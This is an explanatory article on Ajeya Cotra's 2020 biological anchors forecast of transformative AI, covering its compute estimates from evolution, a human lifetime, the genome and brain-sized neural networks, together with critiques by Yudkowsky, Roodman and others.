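# The biological anchors in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI

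## What are biological anchors, and how do they produce a date?

Biological anchors are amounts of computation or information found in nature that forecasters use as starting points for estimating how much computation an advanced AI system would need. The best-known forecast of this kind is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Cotra estimated when a developer could first afford the computation to train a "transformative" AI, and her median estimate was 2052.

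Nobody had built a transformative AI in 2020, so nobody could measure what building one takes. The human brain was the one working example of general intelligence. Scientists can roughly estimate how much computation a brain performs, how long it takes to mature and how long evolution took to produce it. Cotra converted these quantities into the unit of computation that AI developers use for their systems.

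That unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. A total amount of computation is measured in FLOP, and a rate, such as the speed of a chip, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The estimates differ so widely that forecasters compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on parameters, numbers that start out random and are adjusted during training. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky's plain-language guide to Cotra's method, describes training as a massive amount of trial and error: the network labels a photograph "dog" or "cat", and its parameters are then adjusted to make a correct answer more likely next time. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP)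 this process uses.

Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on the economy. In 2020 the world economy was doubling about every 25 years, and a transformative AI would make it grow ten times faster, doubling about every two and a half. The definition doesn't specify how the software works, and Cotra needed something more concrete for the calculation. She told Filan (2021), in the podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that she pictured a single trained model that businesses could copy and use everywhere. A "virtual human" able to do any remote job as well and as cheaply as a person would be enough, though a less capable model might be too.

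### Earlier forecasts from the brain

Forecasters had been comparing computers with brains for decades. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10^13 operations per second. He based this on the retina, the part of the nervous system whose computations scientists understood in most detail. Extrapolating the historical trend in computer power, he predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed around 2010 and expected strong AI (a machine with general, human-level intelligence) around then too. The hardware forecast was good. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky's critical essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil used a higher figure for the brain, 2 × 10^16 operations per second, and predicted that a $1,000 computer would match it in 2023.

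Moravec and Kurzweil were estimating how much computation it takes to run a mind. In machine learning, producing a system usually takes far more computation than running it. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of an image classifier called ResNet-152, which uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times more. Moravec and Kurzweil both knew that hardware is useless without software. Moravec argued that computer power nevertheless set the pace, and Kurzweil devoted a chapter to where the software would come from, but neither estimated how much computation it would take to find that software.

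By Yudkowsky's recollection, someone on the internet attempted this around 2006 by adding up all the computation that brains had performed before modern humans appeared. They got roughly 10^43 operations (Yudkowsky remembers the exponent only as forty-something) and concluded that human-level AI was not coming any time soon. The necessary hardware was therefore either within reach in 2010 or very far off, depending on the method of counting. Cotra told Filan that she saw people's opinions split in a similar way, with some expecting AI "any day now" and others expecting it in perhaps 70 years. Much of her report explores the range between these views by estimating how much computation it would take to search for the right program, given a computer fast enough to run it.

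### The report and its estimate for the brain

In 2016 Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, estimated that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. The organisation wanted to check that estimate more closely because it affected how much money should go to AI risk and how specific the grants could be. Cotra (2020) traces the resulting report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, to discussions with two of the organisation's technical advisors, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, though the conclusions are Cotra's alone. The text is dated July 2020, and Cotra released it on the forum LessWrong on 18 September as *Draft report on AI timelines*. She described the specific estimates as "very much in flux" in her covering note.

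One number enters every anchor except the genome's parameter count: how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do what a brain, or some simpler nervous system, does. Open Philanthropy gave the human case its own investigation. Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

- modelling the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to reproduce what it can do;
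- scaling up from a part, such as the retina or visual cortex, that artificial systems can already imitate;
- using the brain's energy budget and the physics of computation to set an upper limit;
- inferring computing capacity from how much information moves around inside the brain.

Carlsmith gave most weight to modelling the brain's mechanisms, and the central argument multiplies three estimates. A human brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another, and each passes a signal roughly once a second. If reproducing the effect of one signal takes between one and ten FLOP, the whole brain needs somewhere around 10^15 FLOP/s. Neurons may also do complicated things internally, but the brain has about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so these internal processes would dominate the total only if modelling a neuron took more than a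 thousand times as much computation as modelling a synapse.

Carlsmith found it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would match the human brain, and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. These are estimates of how much computation would be enough, so a cleverly designed program might need much less. They do not assume that the brain performs anything like floating-point arithmetic.

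The main uncertainty is in the neuroscience. Researchers have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but in 2020 they still had no simulation that behaved like the real animal across a wide range of conditions. Carlsmith also warned that the experts who agreed to talk may have leaned towards low estimates. Even so, his central figure matters for Moravec's argument because it implies that hardware fast enough to run a brain already existed in 2020. A single chip costing about $10,000 ran at 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, at about $1 billion, reached 4 × 10^17.

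Cotra took 10^15 FLOP/s as the central value for the brain and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much. She reckoned that the model could need ten times less computation than the brain because it would not have to do everything a brain does. But human designs tend to be worse than natural ones. An eye is smaller than a camera, resolves more detail and takes less energy to make, and a brief comparison by Christiano found that manufactured devices typically use ten to a thousand times more energy than their biological equivalents. Cotra allowed a factor of about 100 for this, which leaves a net increase of a factor of ten.

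The result is a model that runs on about 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much material as a person does in one second (three or four words, for a reader). Cotra chose the factor of ten by judgement, without measurement, and put a wide probability distribution around it. Errors in model size lead to larger errors in training compute, because a larger network has more parameters and so needs more training data. In the anchors based on neural networks, Cotra found that a tenfold change in model size changes the training compute about a hundredfold.

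### From a training requirement to a year

The first of the calculation's two parts is the 2020 training requirement, which is the FLOP needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms and architectures. Cotra made six estimates of it. One starts from the computation in all of evolution, one from the computation in a single human lifetime, one from the size of the human genome, and three from the computation needed to train a neural network on the scale of a brain. She weighted each estimate by how plausible she found it and combined them into one probability distribution, which spans about 22 orders of magnitude. She also assigned a further 10% probability to the true requirement exceeding all six, in which case the calculation assumes no transformative AI this century.

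The other side is what a developer can afford, and here three trends do the work.

Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025 and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that this progress would slow as it approached a limit of 10^24 FLOP per dollar.

**Spending.** The largest published training run at the time, for the StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, had cost about $1 million. Cotra expected a $1 billion run by 2025, with spending then doubling every two years until it reached 1% of the annual GDP of the largest economy, which she assumed would grow 3% a year. She based this ceiling on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, from which she inferred that a government might devote about 0.75% of GDP to such an effort for around four years. She raised this to 1% for five years because transformative AI would probably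 have more economic and strategic value than either project. If the final training run takes a fifth of that five-year total, it can cost 1% of one year's GDP.

**Algorithms.** Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured this for image recognition in 2020 and found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving, every 2 to 3.5 years depending on the anchor, because researchers can tune their methods directly to an existing benchmark but not yet to a transformative model. She also capped the total gain by 2100 at between 100-fold and 100,000-fold.

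For any year the comparison is then

*2020 training requirement ÷ gain from algorithms* against *dollars spent on one run × FLOP per dollar.*

For each year, the forecast compares a distribution over the compute needed to train a transformative model with a single estimate of the compute a developer could afford. The share of the distribution below that estimate is the probability that training such a model is affordable by that year.

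As a simplified example, suppose that training a transformative model with 2020 algorithms would take 3 × 10^34 FLOP, the median of Cotra's middle neural-network estimate. For this estimate, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two years, up to a thousandfold reduction.

| Year | Spending on one run | FLOP per dollar | Affordable FLOP | Required FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
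| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^33 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^32 |
| 2045 | $440 billion | 1 × 10^20 | 5 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^31 |

In 2025 the requirement is about ten million times the budget. Twenty years later the run is affordable, mostly because of cheaper hardware and larger budgets. In the table, each trend continues at full speed until it hits its ceiling. Cotra's curves bend gradually, so the budget meets the requirement later. The date also depends heavily on the growth rates, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a later finding that Cotra set growth in effective compute (physical computation multiplied by the gain from algorithms) too low.

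Repeating the comparison across the whole distribution gives the headline forecast. A summary of the report by the research group Epoch AI lists a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, about 47% before 2050, a median of 2052 and about 78% by 2100. The probability rises slowly in the second half of the century because spending, hardware and algorithms all approach their limits. It can never pass 90% because Cotra set aside 10% for the possibility that transformative AI requires more computation than any of the anchors suggest.

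### What the probability refers to

These percentages are the chance that somebody can afford enough computation for the final training run. Cotra used that as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI, but told Filan that it could arrive earlier if several specialised systems, perhaps with some hand-written programming, transformed the economy before any single model could. It could arrive later if developers had the computation but lacked suitable data or training environments. Regulation or a general stall in research would also delay it.

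Cotra guessed that these considerations roughly cancel near the middle of the forecast and rounded the median for transformative AI itself to 2050, with 2040 and 2080 as the earliest and latest medians she considered plausible. But she thought the calculated probabilities were too high for the first few years, when unforeseen obstacles are likely and researchers have little time to find a cheaper route. She thought they were too low for dates more than about 50 years away, because by then the field would probably have found methods that do not depend on scaling up the algorithms of 2020.

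## How are the evolution, lifetime and neural-network figures calculated?

The evolution and lifetime anchors each multiply a rate of computation by a length of time. The neural-network and genome anchors combine a model size with an estimate of how much data a model of that size would need. The six anchors' medians range from about 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP.

### Evolution

The evolution anchor assumes that engineers would search for intelligent systems about as efficiently as natural selection did. Finding a transformative model would then take about as much computation as all the nervous systems in our ancestry performed, from the first neurons to modern humans.

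Cotra needed the length of that period and the amount of computation going on at a typical moment in it. Virtually all animals have neurons, so she dated the first nervous systems to the time when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is roughly 10^16 seconds. For the typical moment she used nematodes, a group of small worms that includes *C. elegans*. With about 7,500 synapses, one such worm might perform 10^4 FLOP/s, and between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive at any time. This gives

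*10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP.*

Worms have tiny nervous systems, but there are so many worms that together they perform about 10^25 FLOP/s. Seven billion people, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, perform slightly less, and the human population has been in the billions for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary history. The population of tiny animals has probably stayed much the same throughout, so they account for most of the total computation in the evolution estimate.

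Cotra saw ways to search more efficiently than evolution did. Natural populations grow as large as their habitat allows, which is probably far larger than an efficient search needs. Luck also plays a large part in which animals survive and breed, whereas engineers could test directly for the abilities they want.

She left the figure at 10^41 anyway, and called this "an easy fudge". Her count might be too low in other respects, since it omits the forerunners of true neurons, and simulating the DNA of the simplest animals might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. Cutting the figure by several orders of magnitude would also have put the evolution anchor below her long-horizon neural-network estimate of 10^38, even though evolution is supposed to be the less efficient way to search. She allowed for the possibility that less computation would be enough by giving the distribution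 a long tail towards smaller amounts.

### A human lifetime

The lifetime anchor treats a person's development from birth to peak productivity as the training run. Cotra supposed that this takes an intelligent person about 32 years, or 10^9 seconds. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain would perform 10^24 FLOP in that time, only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar.

Using 10^24 as the requirement means assuming that the learning algorithms of 2020 were about as efficient as a child's brain. Cotra thought they were much less efficient, so she raised the figure a thousandfold to 10^27. She called the size of the increase somewhat arbitrary, but gave several reasons for making one.

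The most direct evidence came from existing models. OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which a person would need about 3,000 years to read, or roughly 100 of Cotra's 32-year lifetimes. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 played for the equivalent of 200 lifetimes and AlphaStar played for 10,000, but none of these models was close to transformative.

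She also returned to Christiano's comparison of artefacts with their natural counterparts. She thought the energy a device uses while running was a fair analogy for the computation a brain performs each second, but that the computation over a whole childhood was more like the energy needed to build the device. Human products do worse on that measure, typically taking 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make as natural ones. Babies may also have an advantage because they seem to be born with some grasp of faces, physical objects and the structure of language, which a model would have to learn or its designers would have to work out how to build in.

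Even at 10^27, the estimate still assigned a large probability to training runs that companies could already afford. Cotra reasoned that if a run somewhat larger than AlphaStar's could produce a transformative model, some company would probably have paid for it already, or would at least have a product with a massive economic effect. She called this the "efficient markets" argument, after the theory that market prices already reflect what investors know.

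She applied it to all six distributions by ruling out any requirement below 10^23 FLOP, discounting those between 10^23 and 10^27 (less heavily for higher values), and leaving higher ones unchanged. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution, about 10% of the short-horizon one and under 5% of each of the others. The median of the remaining lifetime distribution was 10^28 FLOP.

The cut depends on companies recognising a profitable training run before anyone has tried it. Cotra did not think markets are always efficient, but she expected AI would already be adding far more economic value if the lifetime anchor were right. She saw two ways it could still be right, though she thought both unlikely. A model far smaller than a brain might be enough if it could also learn from feedback that arrives within seconds. Or researchers might find a brain-sized model that learns from far less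 data than the trends suggested.

### A neural network the size of a brain

No biological process corresponds to the three neural-network anchors, as Epoch AI points out. They take only the brain's processing power from biology, and estimate what it would cost to train a network of that power with the methods of 2020. The formula is

*training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8.*

*F* is the computation the model performs in one subjective second, about 10^16 FLOP. *H* is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience that make up one useful data point. The last part, *K × P^0.8*, is the number of data points that a model with *P* parameters needs.

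Cotra estimated *P* from *F* using the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks. A typical network performs between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input. She thought a transformative model would need to process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second, based on how often synapses fire and how fast people read and react. Developers would prefer fewer parameters, to save on data, so she chose a ratio towards the upper end, about 30 FLOP per parameter per second. That gives *P* a central value of 3 × 10^14, close to the number of synapses in a human brain.

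The exponent of 0.8 and the constant *K*, about 1,700, describe how the amount of data needed to train a model grows with its size. Multiplying the parameters by ten multiplies the data points by about six. For 3 × 10^14 parameters, the formula gives about 6.5 × 10^14 data points, or roughly two per parameter. Multiplying the number of data points by *F* gives 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP for every second of horizon length.

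Later research cast doubt on the exponent. DeepMind found in 2022 that developers get the most from a given amount of training compute by increasing data in direct proportion to parameters, which implies an exponent of 1. In a discussion of that result started by the blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Jacob Hilton calculated that a model 100,000 times larger than those of the time would need ten times more training compute than Cotra had estimated. That would delay the forecast by a few years. nostalgebraist replied that the effect is smaller, because Cotra had used a broad range of exponents and already given substantial weight to values of 1 or more.

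### Effective horizon length

The horizon matters far more than the exponent. It measures how long a model must act before a training signal can show whether a change to its parameters helped. The horizon is very short for predicting the next word, and roughly the length of the sentence for judging whether a sentence is true. It might be a few minutes at most for handling customer-service calls, and probably less, since much of what the model has to learn is how to produce sensible English.

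Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible for a transformative model, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. She divided the range into three parts. The fourth column below shows what the formula gives with the central values above, and the last column shows the medians she reported.

| Horizon | Range | Median horizon | Formula with central values (FLOP) | Cotra's median (FLOP) |
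|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2 × 10^32 | 10^31 |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 2 × 10^38 | 10^38 |

(Cotra's text prints 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long range. This looks like a slip, since she says that each range covers three orders of magnitude.)

The formula overshoots her medians by factors of about 20, 7 and 2. This is probably because she gave every term a probability distribution instead of multiplying central values. When the distributions are lopsided or depend on one another, the median of the result can differ from the product of the central values. The gap probably varies because of rounding. Medians of 3 × 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 3 × 10^37 would round to something like the printed figures, and the formula would overshoot all three by about a factor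 of seven.

Cotra's argument for long horizons begins with how slowly neural networks learn. Stochastic gradient descent, the algorithm used to train them, adjusts every parameter slightly after each batch of examples and needs vastly more examples than a person does. A transformative model would have to learn new skills about as quickly as people do, whether it replaced workers across the economy or did original science. Gradient descent had not become much more efficient in decades of use, so she doubted that researchers would soon design by hand an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person.

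The alternative is meta-learning, in which the slow algorithm trains a model that learns in its own, faster way. Natural selection seems to have done something similar over hundreds of millions of generations, producing brains that learn well. But selection takes about a generation to favor a better learner, because the advantage lies in the animal's survival and offspring. For most of the relevant period, a generation lasted months or years. If comparing two slightly different learners takes an equally long training run, each data point requires months or years of experience.

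Cotra used video games to check whether this was consistent with the state of AI in 2020, when no model could master an unfamiliar game as quickly as a person. People need a few hours to get good at one, so she set the horizon at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. She guessed that the model would need at least a tenth of the computing power of a mouse brain, or 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, and 3 × 10^9 parameters. The formula then gives

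*10^11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP.*

The report's stated answer is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, although it prints 10^11 in place of the parameter count, which would give 4 × 10^26. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the training run would cost $200 million. Nobody had a good reason to spend that much on a model that learns video games, so the lack of such a model did not count against the idea that meta-learning works at a large enough scale.

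There are also several ways in which researchers might shorten the horizon:

- People can reward behaviour that tends to pay off later, much as parents praise a child for brushing their teeth.
- A model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together to reach a decision that would otherwise take long experience to learn.
- Skills learned on short problems may carry over to longer ones, as the rules of arithmetic do.
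- The long-term part of a task may be simple enough to learn from a few examples. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's system beat strong players with a horizon of about two minutes, because its excellent fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

A real training run would mix short and long tasks, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. If 1% of the data points take a year each, the average is at least three and a half days. Cotra also tried a model in which a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of the remainder goes to tasks ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. With a share of 80%, the average horizon is 15 minutes, and with 20% it is 4.4 years. She knew of no evidence that would settle which share is closer to the truth, and found that different intuitions about the mixture explained much of the disagreement over timelines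 among the people she spoke to.

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a later Epoch AI study, tentatively concluded that horizon length cannot in practice be used to estimate the training compute of transformative AI. Horizon length is hard to measure accurately, and techniques such as curriculum learning, which moves a model from easy tasks to hard ones, save computation in ways that are hard to account for. This is a serious problem for the neural-network anchors, because the choice of horizon length alone changes their compute estimates by a factor of a million or more.

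The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but gives the model far fewer parameters. Cotra set the parameter count at about 7.5 × 10^8, the size of the genome in bytes, because evolution altered the genome that guides the whole brain's growth rather than each synapse separately. With a typical horizon of about five years, the median is 3 × 10^33 FLOP. She doubted that researchers could soon design a network this compact, because each parameter would have to drive millions of operations at a time. She found it more plausible that the genome indicates how much of an ordinary network's training needs a long horizon. But on this anchor the model that learns video games would have cost under $3 million, so its absence in 2020 is harder to explain.

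### How the estimates are weighted and combined

Cotra gave each estimate a probability of being roughly right about the smallest amount of computation that would be enough.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
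| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these (more is needed) | – | 10% |

Cotra started by estimating a 90% chance that training transformative AI would take no more computation than the evolution anchor. AlphaStar's training run used less computation than evolution performed in a second, and a second of evolution would have produced nothing more intelligent than a tiny jellyfish. She could imagine someone defending 75%, but not 50% or less.

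She then put an 80% probability on the long-horizon network, or an anchor needing less compute, being enough. She called the long-horizon network her "naive default" because it extends existing methods to the scale of the brain without assuming any shortcuts. She gave a combined 35% to the three anchors that need the least compute. She thought the medium horizon was the most likely single case, since techniques for shortening horizons might plausibly turn months into hours but would have more trouble turning them into seconds. The rest went to the long-horizon and evolution anchors. Cotra acknowledged that these weights depend on intuitions that differ from person to person.

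The economist David Roodman objected to combining the estimates this way. He reviewed a draft in April 2020, and his summary appeared in a 2022 forum post, *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*. Cotra's combined distribution is a weighted average of the separate ones, so it gives some probability to every value that any of them does. Roodman pointed out that the frameworks contradict one another although they are supposed to measure the same thing. The standard Bayesian way to combine several uncertain measurements of one quantity is to multiply their distributions and rescale the result, which favours values that are reasonably probable under all of them.

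Averaging two distributions can give a very different result from multiplying them. For example, if two equally uncertain bell curves on a logarithmic scale are centred on 10^28 and 10^41 FLOP, their average has two separate humps or one very wide one. Their product is a single curve, narrower than either original and centred on about 3 × 10^34 FLOP, even if both originals give that value a low probability.

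Several readers replied on the forum that the anchors are rival hypotheses about what the first transformative model will be like, not measurements of one quantity. Only one can be true, since a model cannot have both a short and a long horizon. It is therefore correct to average them according to their probabilities, and multiplying them would be meaningless. This answers the mathematical objection, given how Cotra defined her weights.

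Roodman was more interested in reconciling the frameworks in a single account than in the multiplication. He proposed a model with two levels of training. On the lower level, a single network learns its parameters, as an animal learns during its life. On the upper level, researchers try different designs, as evolution did, and each trial requires a complete training run on the lower level. The total computation would then depend on how many "lifetimes" of training researchers have to run before they find a design that works.

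## Can biology tell us how much computation AI needs?

In her calculation, Cotra assumes that amounts of computation in nature are at least a rough guide to how much AI needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected that assumption in December 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He wrote the essay as a dialogue in which he argues with Moravec, Kurzweil, the person who added up evolution's computation, and finally an imagined spokesperson for Open Philanthropy. In his view, each forecaster corrected the previous one's choice of biological quantity but missed the real mistake, which was to start from biology. Karnofsky published a reply the same month, and several other researchers responded in the comments.

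### Watts and computation

Yudkowsky thinks that comparing an AI's computation with the brain's is no better a basis for a forecast than comparing their energy use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody infers that an AI will need 20 watts, or that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power. If similar consumption of a resource were a sound basis for a forecast, we could forecast AI from the brain's energy use as well as from its computation, and we plainly can't.

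Yudkowsky argues that people reject the energy comparison because they know something about how bodies turn food into nerve impulses and how chips use electricity, and can see how little the two have in common. They know much less about how a brain uses computation, and nothing about how the first human-level AI will use it. He expects that anyone who learned the details would find differences just as large.

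He gives one reason from computer science. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain can complete only about 100 steps in sequence in the time it takes to recognise something. It compensates by doing a vast number of things in parallel. A chip performs billions of steps a second, one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one with the same number of operations, but the reverse is not generally true, so a chip should need far fewer operations than a brain for some tasks.

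Yudkowsky also puts the brain's energy efficiency at about half a million times below the physical limit. One commenter disputed this, because the limit usually quoted applies only to computation that is infinitely slow or wrong half the time. Another commenter replied that energy efficiency was irrelevant, since the question is how many operations a mind needs. That reply weakens Yudkowsky's use of the figure too.

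Karnofsky replied that comparing the power consumption of AI and the brain fails for reasons that do not apply to comparing their computation. He would be interested in power consumption if AI performance rose steadily with it, if AI had begun to master vision and speech just as its power consumption approached the brain's, and if no better measure were available. He thought computation met these conditions. He also thought researchers were more likely to match the efficiency of the brain's software than that of its hardware.

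In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on AI and evolution, defended the focus on computation. He noted that the computation used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude while human labour had grown by only a few, and he judged that hardware accounted for more of the progress.

This is good evidence that computation is worth measuring, but a forecaster could use it without knowing anything about brains. Biology adds a guess about how much computation is enough, and the evidence for that guess is weaker. Yudkowsky argued against Moravec that if matching nature's computation were enough to match its abilities, the supercomputers of 1988 should have come closer to a spider's vision and agility. Cotra's method partly avoids this objection because it also counts the computation needed for training.

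### What designers know

In Yudkowsky's own account, timing depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much designers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. Biology gives us a single data point, the amount of computing power that natural selection needed using methods very unlike an engineer's.

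He illustrates the gap with a joke law, under which the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could calculate the date of the disaster without knowing the IQ needed today.

Knowledge tends to accumulate, so the computation needed for AI should fall. Yudkowsky says he dismissed the evolution estimate as far too high around 2006 for this reason. He had not foreseen that researchers would use gradient descent, but he expected them to learn something about designing minds before they had enough computation to rerun evolution. That approach appealed mainly to people who had no idea how to design a mind. He likewise predicts that developers will find a method that needs less computation than Cotra's brain-sized networks, because they want to use as little as possible and three decades is long enough to find one.

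The field's history shows how hard it is to predict which route that will be. Moravec had little reason to count training in 1988, when a typical chess program searched possible moves and needed no large training run. In 2007 the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, combined 107 separate models. Yudkowsky explains that nobody then had a standard way to improve a single model by using much more computation.

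For readers who insist on using biology, he suggests a balance between two anchors: the computation evolution used and the computation needed to run one brain. A researcher in 1960 with an unlimited computer might have had to run a huge evolutionary tournament between programs, using about 10^43 operations. By 2020, gradient descent had lowered the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude, bringing it closer to that of one brain. More knowledge should lower it further.

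Yudkowsky offers this as a slight improvement to a bad method. His own benchmark is an imaginary textbook from the future that explains how to build an AI on a home computer from 1995. He also advises against predicting a date by extrapolating the balance, because nobody knows how quickly it will change.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied in the comments that Cotra's framework already does this, with anchors towards both ends and an allowance for better algorithms. Cotra also meant each anchor to represent a broad range of unknown methods that need similar amounts of computation, so her forecast does not depend on any one method. Yudkowsky's remaining objection is that a new approach may use computation differently, which a steady reduction in the computation needed by the old approach would not capture.

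Computer chess gives some idea of how much knowledge matters compared with hardware. In the same comments, Christiano described a comparison between the program that won the 1995 world computer championship and a modern one. Modern algorithms would have cut the spending on computation needed to win that championship about 50-fold, and modern hardware would have cut it far more than 1,000-fold, so hardware mattered more for reaching the 1995 standard. But software mattered more for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old algorithms could not realistically have done so with any amount of hardware. Like the 2015 standard in 1995, transformative AI was a level of performance that nobody had reached when Cotra wrote, so the second comparison is more relevant, and it favours Yudkowsky.

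In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful. His main defence is that if training a brain-sized network would work, its cost puts a rough limit on how long transformative AI should take, and a cheaper method would only bring the date forward. Cotra had likewise written that once training such a network is affordable, somebody may plausibly have succeeded by that method or any cheaper one.

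The defence fails if no amount of computation would make the compute-heavy route work. Yudkowsky suspected that none would, because existing architectures might stop improving. Karnofsky did not expect the exact design of GPT-3 to be enough, but thought that something fairly close to it probably would be, given decades of new ideas and training environments. This disagreement is about neural networks, and facts about the brain cannot settle it.

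### Platt's law

Yudkowsky was also suspicious because Cotra's 2020 report had a median of about 2050, and the writer Charles Platt had observed that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years in the future. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge cited Platt's observation in a 1993 NASA speech, whose abstract predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Yudkowsky guessed that Vinge chose that number as a joke at his own expense, since later in the speech he gave a more careful range of 2005 to 2030. Yudkowsky suspected that Cotra's forecast came out at thirty years because its inputs were adjustable and that number sounds reasonable to forecasters in any decade.

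In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson answers that a sound method might give 2050 whenever anyone used it, and that somebody happened to use it in 2020. The spokesperson adds that Cotra's method would have given about the same date if used in earlier years. Yudkowsky is not persuaded, because it is easy to find a rule that fits the past once the past is known.

Past forecasts have often put AI a few decades away, but not reliably thirty years, so they fit Platt's law only loosely. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, plotted forecasts collected by the research group AI Impacts against a line for the law. He thought they matched well enough for a half-joking rule. Karnofsky disagreed. He expected a trend line through the data to put AI more than thirty years away at the time of Cotra's report, and a regression confirmed this. Removing every forecast later than 2100 improved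 the fit and left a median of 25 years.

Readers of the report have come away with different forecasts. After reading it, Karnofsky put his median for transformative AI 40 years away, while several people he knew who had drawn on the same analysis expected it within 15. He also pointed out that if transformative AI arrives around the middle of this century, "a few decades" would have been a good answer for most of the recent past.

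Karnofsky defended Moravec on the same grounds. On Yudkowsky's account, Moravec's date of 2010 would slip only to 2020 if his estimate of the brain was a thousand times too low. Karnofsky expected transformative AI around 2060, so he thought Moravec had missed by several decades, but had still done much better than the usual view in 1988, which was that AI was nowhere close. If AI arrives as early as Yudkowsky expects, Moravec's forecast looks even better.

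Yudkowsky may also have misread Moravec's *Mind Children*. Commenters found that the 1988 book has a section headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which implies 2028. Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to be powerful enough for a humanlike machine before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to be powerful enough by 2030. Christiano thought Moravec meant that human-level AI would arrive between those dates.

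Christiano also objected to Yudkowsky's claim that biological forecasts never work, because Yudkowsky had not compared them with any other method. Yudkowsky offers no alternative method and advises planning for no more than about two years' warning. The match with Platt's law is a good reason to look closely at Cotra's judgement calls, such as the weights she gave the anchors, but it cannot show which of them are wrong.

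### Uninformative or too high?

Yudkowsky argues that Cotra's estimate is worthless and also that it is predictably too high, two complaints that are hard to reconcile. He has the Open Philanthropy character point this out and ask him to choose between two positions. One is that the report's method would work, which makes the forecast a soft upper bound, probably late because someone may find a method that needs less computation. The other is that the method might fail, in which case the forecast is not a bound and the true date could as easily be later.

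Yudkowsky concedes that "there's some justice to that" and restates his view as two claims. He argues that the biological estimate, on its own, provides very little information about when AI will arrive, and that his own understanding of AI separately leads him to expect it sooner than Cotra does. He declines to name a median year, but accepts that his behaviour implies one well before 2050.

Given the restatement, flaws in the anchors are not an argument for an earlier date. Someone who rejects the anchors still needs other evidence, presumably from AI research itself, to conclude that AI is near.

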